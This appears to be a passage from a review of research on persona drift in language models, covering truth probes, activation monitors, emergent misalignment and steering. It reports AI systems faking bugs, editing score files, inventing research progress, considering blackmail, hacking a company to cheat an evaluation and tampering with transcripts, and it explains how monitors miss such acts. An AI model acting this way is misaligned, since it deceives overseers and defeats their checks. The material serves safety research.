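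The reading would also flip if the model had really come to represent the flat Earth as true, which would give (3, 4). We can't tell from a flipped reading alone which of these happened.

### Factuality readings over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, observed such flips, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions, filled in each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". A probe trained on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, gave each answer a factuality score φ. They summarised the scores as

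margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)].

The margin is positive if the probe separates the answers correctly overall and negative if it reverses them. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers as examples. The margin became negative, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The probe may have been detecting whichever answer the situation called for. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with opposite-day questions included, still labelled by the real facts, and used this version for the later conversations.

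In one conversation, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras, supposed energy centres in the body, and eventually called itself a god. Gemma had not written the replies in either conversation, but the researchers presented them as its own. The factuality margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's percentage of correct answers changed in a similar way.

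| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The "correct" answers about consciousness are open to dispute, since the researchers counted the model's denials of subjective experience as factual. This is less of a problem for the chakras conversation, which shows the same flip.

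In a third script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the factuality readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play, because a real change in knowledge or belief would not reverse with every message. They also point out that replaying someone else's script had much the same effect as a conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies. When the model was asked to review its chakras conversation and the reply criticised its earlier claims, the margin moved much of the way back but did not become positive. Science-fiction stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did, even when they were about a language model gaining consciousness.

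The swings are good evidence against a lasting change, but they don't show that the model keeps a separate representation of the facts while it argues. Its assessment might change completely for one message and change back for the next.

Retraining a probe on opposite-day questions also doesn't rule out that it tracks what the speaker believes. On opposite day, a speaker says false things without believing them, so a probe that tracks belief could ignore those falsehoods, but the speaker in the chakras conversation appears sincere.

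The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and almost absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day flip, but it answered the consciousness questions at about chance even without a conversation, so the researchers couldn't test it on the rest.

The preceding conversation could also change the effect of steering. Before the model answered, the researchers pushed its activations along a direction that normally made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras, while after the consciousness conversation it still made it answer "yes" more often. This direction came from a different token position than the factuality readings, so the result doesn't show whether those readings affect the answers.

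### A scholar in the year 1500

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested whether truth readings affect models' answers. Ghosh asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, they labelled as true 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without it. The truth probes' readings on these statements also moved towards "true".

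When Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect shrank by only 0 to 13 per cent. Suppose the persona had raised the share of falsehoods the model called true from 5 to 65 per cent. Shrinking that 60-point rise by 13 per cent would still leave the share at about 57 per cent.

A truth probe at the position of the answer seemed more likely to capture the persona's influence on the answers, because its readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with them. But it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of that influence. Ghosh found similar results when the models wrote full sentences.

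Ghosh is more confident about the change in the models' answers than about its mechanism, and he tested only linear probes. The models might have used other truth directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis that truth has a range of directions, some general and some specific to a subject. Removing a general direction might leave one for medicine or astronomy intact. Even so, using Ghosh's probes would correct few of the scholar's falsehoods.

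### Traits and preferences in another character

Directions for character traits also seem to depend on the role. Researchers normally derive a trait's direction from the Assistant's activations. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, rederives the directions for traits such as assertiveness under assigned personas. The new directions differ materially from the Assistant's, and the differences are consistent across traits and personas.

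These differences corresponded to differences in how steering affected behaviour and how well probes worked. To see why, suppose the assertiveness direction for a pirate had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the one for the Assistant. Steering the pirate by 10 along the Assistant's direction would move its activations only 10 × 0.6 = 6 along the pirate's direction, and √(10² − 6²) = 8 at right angles to it. The steering would be weaker than intended and might have side effects. Similarly, assertive and unassertive pirate replies that lay 10 apart along the pirate's direction would be only 6 apart on a probe along the Assistant's direction, so a cut-off chosen for the Assistant could misclassify many of them.

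Some directions carry over better between personas. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B would choose. A probe trained on the Assistant also predicted and steered the choices of quite different personas, including an evil persona whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the Assistant's.

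This direction seems to represent what the current character prefers. Suppose the Assistant would rather write a thank-you note than a threat, and the evil persona would rather write the threat. Activations would then extend further along the direction for the note under the Assistant and for the threat under the evil persona. If researchers had looked only at the Assistant and named the direction "harmless task", its meaning would seem to reverse when the persona changed, even though "preferred task" would describe it in both cases. A direction can therefore seem to change its meaning because researchers gave it the wrong name.

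### Changed belief, point of view or a faulty probe

The same could apply to truth probes. When a probe's reading flips to true, the model may now represent the claim as true, or it may represent what its character believes. The probe may also be responding to something else that changes with the role, such as whether the reply follows instructions.

If a model has come to believe a claim, it should defend the claim and reason from it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested both with historical characters such as Darwin. The researchers added a claim to the model's earlier reply that came from the character's era and is false by modern standards. They then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a question whose answer depended on it. They also measured how far training had moved the truth readings of false claims, on a scale where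 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. The last, on bad medical advice, causes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly well beyond the topic it was trained on.

| Training | Rise in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
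| Imitating replies in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is based on different false claims. Its truth reading covers claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover a wider set. But the first two rows are based on the same characters and claims, and the contrast between them is large. After learning to imitate a character such as Darwin, the model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as that character.

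For all 15 characters, persona prompts alone lowered the truth readings of false claims less when the character would have believed the claim than when the character would have rejected it. But the two kinds of false claim still had similar readings. This is compatible with Ghosh's result, since readings can shift towards what a character believes without the model treating those beliefs as true.

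The behavioural tests have a weakness, however. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that prompting alone can't reveal what a model really thinks, because the model can base its response on anything in the prompt. "Many experts disagree" may itself prompt the model to speak more like a cautious assistant, and the model would then withdraw the claim because its role had changed again, regardless of what it had represented before.

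### Evidence that probes track the wrong thing

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether the probes themselves are at fault. They collected 8,916 replies from three models that answered factual questions both as the Assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In this comparison, a probe could separate true replies from false ones just by detecting the persona prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both replies after the same persona prompt.

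They tested eight existing probes and a new one. The new probe's training data included questions that the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so the model could not both tell the truth and obey. The two-number example showed why this kind of conflict is needed.

Another test paired truth with disobedience more directly. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but disobeys, while "[11]" is wrong but obeys. The table shows each probe's AUC in Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false replies above true ones.

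| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
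| True and false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes did worse than chance when both replies followed the same persona prompt, so a "true" reading from either would be misleading there. But obedience can't be the whole explanation, because the third and fourth probes did very badly in the brackets test and still did well with the personas. In the newer Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe showed the reverse pattern. It passed the brackets test and two other tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 with the persona prompt.

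The last row is the best evidence that a prompted persona doesn't erase the Assistant's assessment of what is true, because a simple probe could still read information about that assessment while the model was in character. The new training data accounts for at most the rise from 0.885 to 0.976 with the same persona prompt, since the new probe also learned from an additional topic. The fourth probe had already recovered most of the distinction without forced wrong answers.

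### What would separate the explanations

A model that represents a point of view should have two readable states, one for what is true and one for what its character believes. This would fit the proposal by Marks and colleagues that the Assistant is one of many characters a model can simulate. There is some evidence for both. The new probe of von Klinski and colleagues recovers what is true when the model has a persona. In the study of historical characters, a separate probe for claims the character would endorse had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, so the two were almost unrelated.

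But that second probe may only have detected old-fashioned ideas. To rule this out, researchers could keep the statement fixed and change the character. The second probe's reading for "Bad air causes cholera" should be high when the model plays a Victorian who believes it and low when it plays a modern doctor. The truth reading should be low both times. If the model had come to believe the claim while playing the Victorian, both readings should be high in that role.

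von Klinski and colleagues ran a related test with a character who privately holds a false belief but might not express it, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The new probe separated true answers from false ones perfectly in Llama 3.3 70B, despite Nora's belief. Several older probes were much less accurate, so they may have partly tracked what the character believed. This test addresses the gap that opposite-day training leaves, because Nora is mistaken rather than insincere.

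Researchers also need independent evidence of what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that many models trained to say the opposite of what they believe could not be shown to hold those beliefs. They built 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs they could verify from the written reasoning. Probes that had worked on models told to lie did much worse on these. The new probe worked on prompted characters, but it may not work on models that training has changed more deeply.

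Nobody has yet tried the new probe on a long conversation in which the role develops gradually. Gemma 3 27B would be a convenient model to start with, since both von Klinski and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues studied it. If the new probe still gave higher readings to the factual answers about chakras after the model had called itself a god, the original flip would probably be due to the earlier probe. If the new probe's readings flipped too, it might have a flaw that the existing tests miss, or the conversation might have changed the model's assessment of the facts in a way that a persona prompt does not.

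## Detecting an unwanted shift

A developer who could detect a model leaving its usual mode could hold back a reply, pause the conversation or ask a person to look at it. The model's text gives some warning, but a model can tamper with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), models involved in the incident tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Activations are probably harder to disguise. But a monitor that reads them with probes has to work after the model has stopped being the Assistant, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* suggests that probes may become less reliable then.

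### From a direction to an alarm

To build a monitor, a developer chooses a direction, a token position at which to read it, and a threshold. On each turn, the software computes how far the activation at that position extends along the direction and raises an alarm if the result crosses the threshold. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a linear probe on one layer as the usual starting point. It also discusses versions that need more compute, such as adding a description of the monitoring task to the prompt before applying the probe.

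A reading at the response-onset position comes early enough to stop the reply, but it may not predict the reply, since the same prompt can lead to different ones. A reading averaged over the whole reply reflects what the model did, but the user may have seen the reply by the time the reading is available.

Setting the alarm threshold also involves a trade-off between catching drifted replies and flagging ordinary ones. Suppose a monitor uses the Assistant Axis, on which ordinary replies average 10 and drifted ones average 5, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. An alarm that goes off below 5.35 flags only 1 per cent of ordinary replies, but catches only 57 per cent of drifted ones. Raising the threshold to 7.56 catches 90 per cent of drifted replies, but flags 11 per cent of ordinary ones.

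The AUC of 0.96 in this example is too low to catch 90 per cent of drifted replies with 1 per cent false alarms. That would require the averages to be 3.6 standard deviations apart instead of 2.5, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.995. Miao and colleagues' refusal probe scored 0.998 in Llama, and the new truth probe of von Klinski and colleagues scored about 0.98 on characters with false beliefs.

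The developer also has to set the threshold using replies like the ones it will monitor. If the threshold were set using only coding conversations, the alarm might go off whenever a user was upset, because sympathetic replies are probably lower on the Assistant Axis.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a shift, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of shifts but raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 shifts and raises 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are real.

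In general, if p is the proportion of conversations with a shift, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

The table gives this share for the same monitor when shifts are more or less common.

| Conversations that contain a shift | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

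Some unwanted behaviour is common enough for the first row to apply. One example is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found it in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts by three leading open models at three common benchmarks. Those figures may be too high, because Goodfire's examples include models reasoning about hidden tests as well as models copying solutions from memory. Still, a monitor for reward hacking on these benchmarks would have many real cases to detect.

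Repeated readings make a false alarm more likely. If each turn has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a conversation of 15 turns has a 14 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Watching for more kinds of shift has the same effect. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compiled an inventory of 53 traits to study with directions in open-weight models. A monitor with 53 independent alarms, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm on 41 per cent of readings. In practice, the readings for different traits would overlap, so the increase would be smaller. To reduce false alarms, a developer could wait until several turns in a row cross the threshold, though this would delay the warning.

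A more common remedy is to add a second stage. Suppose a slower reviewer examines the 1,089 flagged conversations, and also catches 90 per cent of real shifts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would keep 81 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so 89 per cent of the final alarms would be real. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If sad conversations mislead both the probe and the reviewer, the second stage will remove far fewer false alarms.

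Anthropic ran a large search of this kind, using text instead of activations, after its models gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to run without an internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

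Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but doesn't show that the detection rate is high. A search that missed 30 per cent of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found only three incidents because its selection method had missed some transcripts with internet access, and later stages can't recover a case that the first stage leaves out.

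### Persona vectors and the coming reply

A monitor for drift needs a direction in the model's activations for each trait the model might drift towards. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automatic way to find these directions. Given the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the software writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's activations when its replies show the trait and when they don't.

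The researchers tested the method on Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly with vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Adding each vector to the activations produced the expected behaviour. For example, the evil vector made the model begin to talk about unethical acts.

To test the vectors as monitors, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various questions. They took the readings before the model replied. For all three traits, the reading tended to be high when the reply then showed the trait.

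These system prompts make the test easier than monitoring a real conversation. Suppose prompts that discourage a trait all give readings near 0 and trait scores near 10 out of 100, while prompts that encourage it give readings near 10 and scores near 90. The readings and scores would correlate almost perfectly, even if the readings didn't predict which replies to the encouraging prompts showed more of the trait. A developer could also get much the same warning by reading the system prompt.

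When a model drifts, its system prompt stays the same and the conversation changes. A harder test would therefore use one neutral system prompt for several similar conversations and check whether the readings predict which of them will produce a sycophantic reply.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful replies

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has drifted, but not what it is drifting towards. The paper *The Assistant Axis* tested whether a model's position on the axis in one turn predicts harmful behaviour in the next. The researchers gave each model one of 275 roles and asked it one of 10 harmless questions, making 2,750 different first turns. They then followed each first turn with each of 440 harmful requests, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, and measured how often the model gave a harmful reply.

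Models that were further from the Assistant in the first turn gave harmful replies more often in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 in size, so position accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in the harmful reply rate (the correlation squared). Each rate was an average over 440 requests, which removes much of the randomness of individual replies, so position would predict a single reply less well.

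Much of the remaining variation depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. In this test, distance from the Assistant was therefore only weak evidence that the next reply would be harmful. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, so an alarm based on the axis would miss few of them, but it would also flag many harmless replies from roles like the angel.

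That might not hold for other kinds of harm. The requests were openly harmful, so a model had to abandon the Assistant's usual standards to comply. A coding agent could fake its test results in the Assistant's ordinary manner, perhaps without moving along the axis.

The experiment also assigned the roles openly, and the role prompt was still in the conversation when the harmful request was made. A classifier given only the role prompt, such as "you are a demon," could also predict harmful responses. To find out what the axis adds, researchers would have to compare it with such a classifier, preferably on conversations without assigned roles.

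Adding a second direction might help tell angels from demons. Suppose both have a position of 4 on the Assistant Axis, but the angel has a reading of 1 along the evil vector and the demon has a reading of 8. An alarm that required both a low position and a high evil reading would go off only for the demon. However, it might miss drift that is harmful without being malicious. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the Assistant and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. A model can do this while sounding devoted and kind, so the evil reading might stay low.

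A drift monitor could be most useful in conversations like this. The researchers distinguish them from conversations in which the user sets out to get bad behaviour, either with a single jailbreak or by escalating slowly. A filter that reads the user's messages has a reasonable chance of spotting a jailbreak prompt, but it has less to detect when the user is only asking for comfort.

### Shifts caused by training

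Training can shift a model in every conversation, as in emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about a single subject. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

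The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find what had changed inside the model. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after training, and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned replies. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

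The most effective feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Such a persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini normally referred to its role as ChatGPT, but versions rewarded for incorrect answers sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or mentioned DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak.

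The toxic persona feature's activation distinguished the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and the most relevant features increased so consistently that measuring the increase on a single prompt was enough to distinguish them. But this partly follows from how the researchers found the features. They had ranked them by their average increase in nine misaligned models, so a highly ranked feature was bound to be more active in at least some of those models. The result would be stronger if they had tested the feature only on models that were not used to choose it.

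More usefully, the feature sometimes predicted misalignment from a training procedure before the model's sampled replies showed it. This is plausible because rare behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If one reply in 1,000 is malicious, a sample of 44 will contain none about 96 per cent of the time. But a feature can be slightly more active in all 44, and averaging its activity across them reduces random variation by a factor of √44, or about 6.6.

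When unwanted shifts are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. This is less of a problem when checking versions of a model than when monitoring conversations. A developer may monitor millions of conversations but train only dozens of versions, so it can investigate every alarm about a version. It can also compare each version with the model it started from, while a conversation has no such exact baseline.

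*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Misaligned training strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. The weakened identity features suggest that a developer could look for signs that a model is losing its usual character, as well as signs that it is gaining a bad one.

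Some harmful effects of training may not involve a toxic character. Wang and colleagues also trained models that exploited flaws in real coding tasks. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become broadly misaligned. A monitor for the toxic persona feature might miss such a change, particularly if the model remained polite.

Persona vectors can help detect an unwanted shift even before training begins. Anthropic used them to estimate how much each example in a dataset would strengthen a trait. To check the estimates on real conversations, it trained models on high-scoring, low-scoring or randomly chosen examples. The high-scoring examples strengthened the trait more than the random ones did, and the low-scoring ones usually had the opposite effect.

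This pattern held after a language model had removed examples that openly showed the trait. A person could easily overlook some of the remaining examples. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play had high scores for sycophancy, and replies that answered vague questions without clarification tended to promote hallucination. Flagging such data can reveal a likely cause of a shift, but only if the developer has thought to measure the relevant trait.

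### Words that reveal a plan

The J-lens can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, because its word lists aren't limited to traits chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, uses it to study six scenarios from audits of Claude models.

In the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut Claude down. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the J-lens as Claude read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Just before Claude replied, the J-lens still showed "leverage", along with "threatening". Yet Claude never attempted blackmail in the ordinary runs. The words seem to show that Claude had noticed the opportunity, but a blackmail alarm triggered by them would have been false.

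Claude held back partly because it recognised that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for "fictional" and related words, it sometimes attempted blackmail, though it still usually declined, reasoning that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation. The J-lens may therefore be useful for checking safety tests. If "fictional" ranks highly throughout a test, good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real situation.

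Other audits caught Claude Opus 4.6 misbehaving. After failing to find a bug in some software, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the word "add", before Claude had written anything that suggested deception. In another session, it was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it wrote the false numbers.

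An alarm for the word "fake" would have trouble distinguishing these cases. The word appeared when Opus 4.6 was inventing a bug, where it referred to the model's own deception. It also appeared when Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test and when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised that someone had planted false search results to manipulate it. In those two cases, it referred to something the model had read, although Opus 4.5 then misled the user by ignoring the planted results and reporting invented research progress. Choosing a threshold would also require counting how often "fake" appears in ordinary sessions, such as those about counterfeit goods or test data.

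The researchers also examined two models with implanted faults. One had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score a model's replies during training, and its J-lens lists included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its lists included "secretly" and "trick". These words appeared on ordinary prompts, where the replies would have given a reader little reason for suspicion.

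The J-lens can detect a conflict without predicting how the model will resolve it. For example, Claude usually went on to argue for an option it had earlier rejected, even when "BUT" appeared in the lists. The researchers warn that the lens could also miss a well-practised bad behaviour entirely, because a model might carry it out automatically without representing it in words the lens can find.

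The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present in *Circuits Updates*, may help with noise. The original lens averages a model's sensitivities over many token positions with equal weight, although some positions contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. It was better than the original at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the work as preliminary.

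### Turning activations into sentences

A sentence could distinguish "I am inventing a fake bug" from "these search results are fake", which a list of single words can't do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write such sentences. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a written explanation, and the reconstructor predicts h from that explanation alone.

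The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text, since an untrained verbaliser produced nonsense. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that led to accurate reconstructions. They measured accuracy by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

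An explanation could score highly without mentioning the model's mode. In the three models studied in *The Assistant Axis*, the main differences between personas accounted for 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. If the same were true of Claude, an explanation could in principle omit most information about Claude's persona and still score 0.7.

The explanations also sometimes include false details about the text the model has read, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes rather than relying on single statements.

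The researchers tested some explanations by editing them. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the explanation suggested that Claude planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and also replaced related words such as "carrots". They converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude along the difference between them. Claude then ended the next line with "mouse" or a related word about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation had captured something Claude used, though some of the new lines were odd.

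An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Explanations suggested that Claude had wrongly inferred from small clues that the user was a native speaker of that language. In five such conversations, the explanations mentioned the language well before Claude began to write in it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The case shows that an explanation can give early warning of an unexpected shift and help someone trace its cause, although a change of language isn't a change of mode.

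Claims about what a model believes, such as that it is being tested, are harder to check because nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore compared conversations that should differ in how much they look like tests. Explanations mentioned testing more often for safety evaluations than for real users' conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

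These results are what we would expect if the explanations reveal Claude's suspicions. But the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it might recover the content of the conversation from the activation and conclude on its own that the conversation looks like a test, even if Claude had not. Linear probes have the advantage of being too simple to do much reasoning of this kind. Steering along the difference between explanations with and without the suspicion would be a better check because it could show whether the suspicion affects what Claude does.

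Natural language autoencoders are better suited to investigation than to constant monitoring, because the verbaliser has to write several paragraphs for each reading, while a probe needs only one dot product. The researchers recommend them mainly for audits. In one test, automated auditors had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Those with access to the autoencoder's explanations did better than those without, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the problem.

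### What developers run in late 2026

Developers have a growing reason to monitor activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published by Anthropic on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The update sets out priorities but doesn't show that Anthropic already uses such a monitor to catch misaligned behaviour.

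OpenAI uses activation probes as the first layer of a system for monitoring its internal use of its models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and human staff. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes read the model's activations at every token it writes and pass on anything concerning.

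The layers are a sensible response to the difficulty of detecting rare events, which is especially severe when a probe checks every token. Even if the probe raised a false alarm on only 1 token in 100,000, it would do so in about 1 per cent of 1,000-token replies.

Goodfire's research suggests that probes can supplement text monitors. Its researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial coding examples. Probes for reward hacking worked well outside their training data and caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning had missed. The internet passages that most strongly activated the direction included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests. The direction may therefore respond to the subject of cheating as well as the act, so a model honestly reviewing someone else's cheating might set off an alarm.

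Activation probes are also used against misuse, in which a person tries to get dangerous help from a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that run a probe first, then classifiers that need more compute. The probes make the systems robust to jailbreaks with a small fraction of the compute needed to check everything with a language model.

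In many conversations, separate probes for misuse, misaligned behaviour and a change of mode would give different results, as these invented cases illustrate.

| Conversation | Misuse by the user | Misaligned behaviour | Change of mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user disguises a request for weapon instructions, and the Assistant answers in its normal manner | Yes | No | No |
| A user has the model play a criminal in order to get working malware | Yes | No | Yes |
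| A coding agent politely reports test results that it has made up | No | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A lonely user asks for comfort, and the model gradually becomes a possessive lover | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| A child asks for a story told by a dragon | No | No | Yes, but a welcome one |

The deployed probes are evidence that reading activations on a large scale is practical, but they have other targets, so they aren't evidence that anyone can reliably detect persona drift. A probe for misuse could work perfectly and still miss a model that has drifted into acting like a possessive lover. A probe for the model's mode could flag a dragon that the user asked the model to play, so it would also need to consider the user's request.

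It is unclear whether any developer runs a monitor specifically for persona drift. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood. A developer could test its existing probes on long emotional conversations, including many in which the model remained a sensible Assistant. The detection rate would show whether probes built for misuse or misalignment also detect drift, and the false-alarm rate would show how well they distinguish a model that has lost its character from one that is being kind.

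## Preventing an unwanted shift by changing activations or training

A monitor can warn a developer about a shift, but preventing one requires changing the model's activations while it writes or its weights through training. A change to the activations can apply at every token or only when a condition holds.

Constant steering adds the same vector at every token. *The Assistant Axis* tested it on persona-based attacks, which ask a model to play a character who would go along with harmful requests. Without steering, the three models gave harmful replies to 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of these attacks, but to only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the same requests without a character. When steering towards the Assistant prevented a harmful reply, the models mostly still engaged with the request but answered harmlessly, so refusals rose only slightly.

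Steering that is always on also affects conversations that need no correction. When Anthropic steered models against bad traits learned in training, the traits weakened but the models became less capable.

### Activation capping

Activation capping changes an activation only if it has fallen too low along the Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer, the rule is

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. Despite the name, this sets a floor.

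Take h = (0.5, 2), v = (1, 0) and τ = 1.2. The activation extends 0.5 along v, so h·v − τ = −0.7. That is below zero, so the rule gives

(0.5, 2) − (1, 0) × (−0.7) = (1.2, 2).

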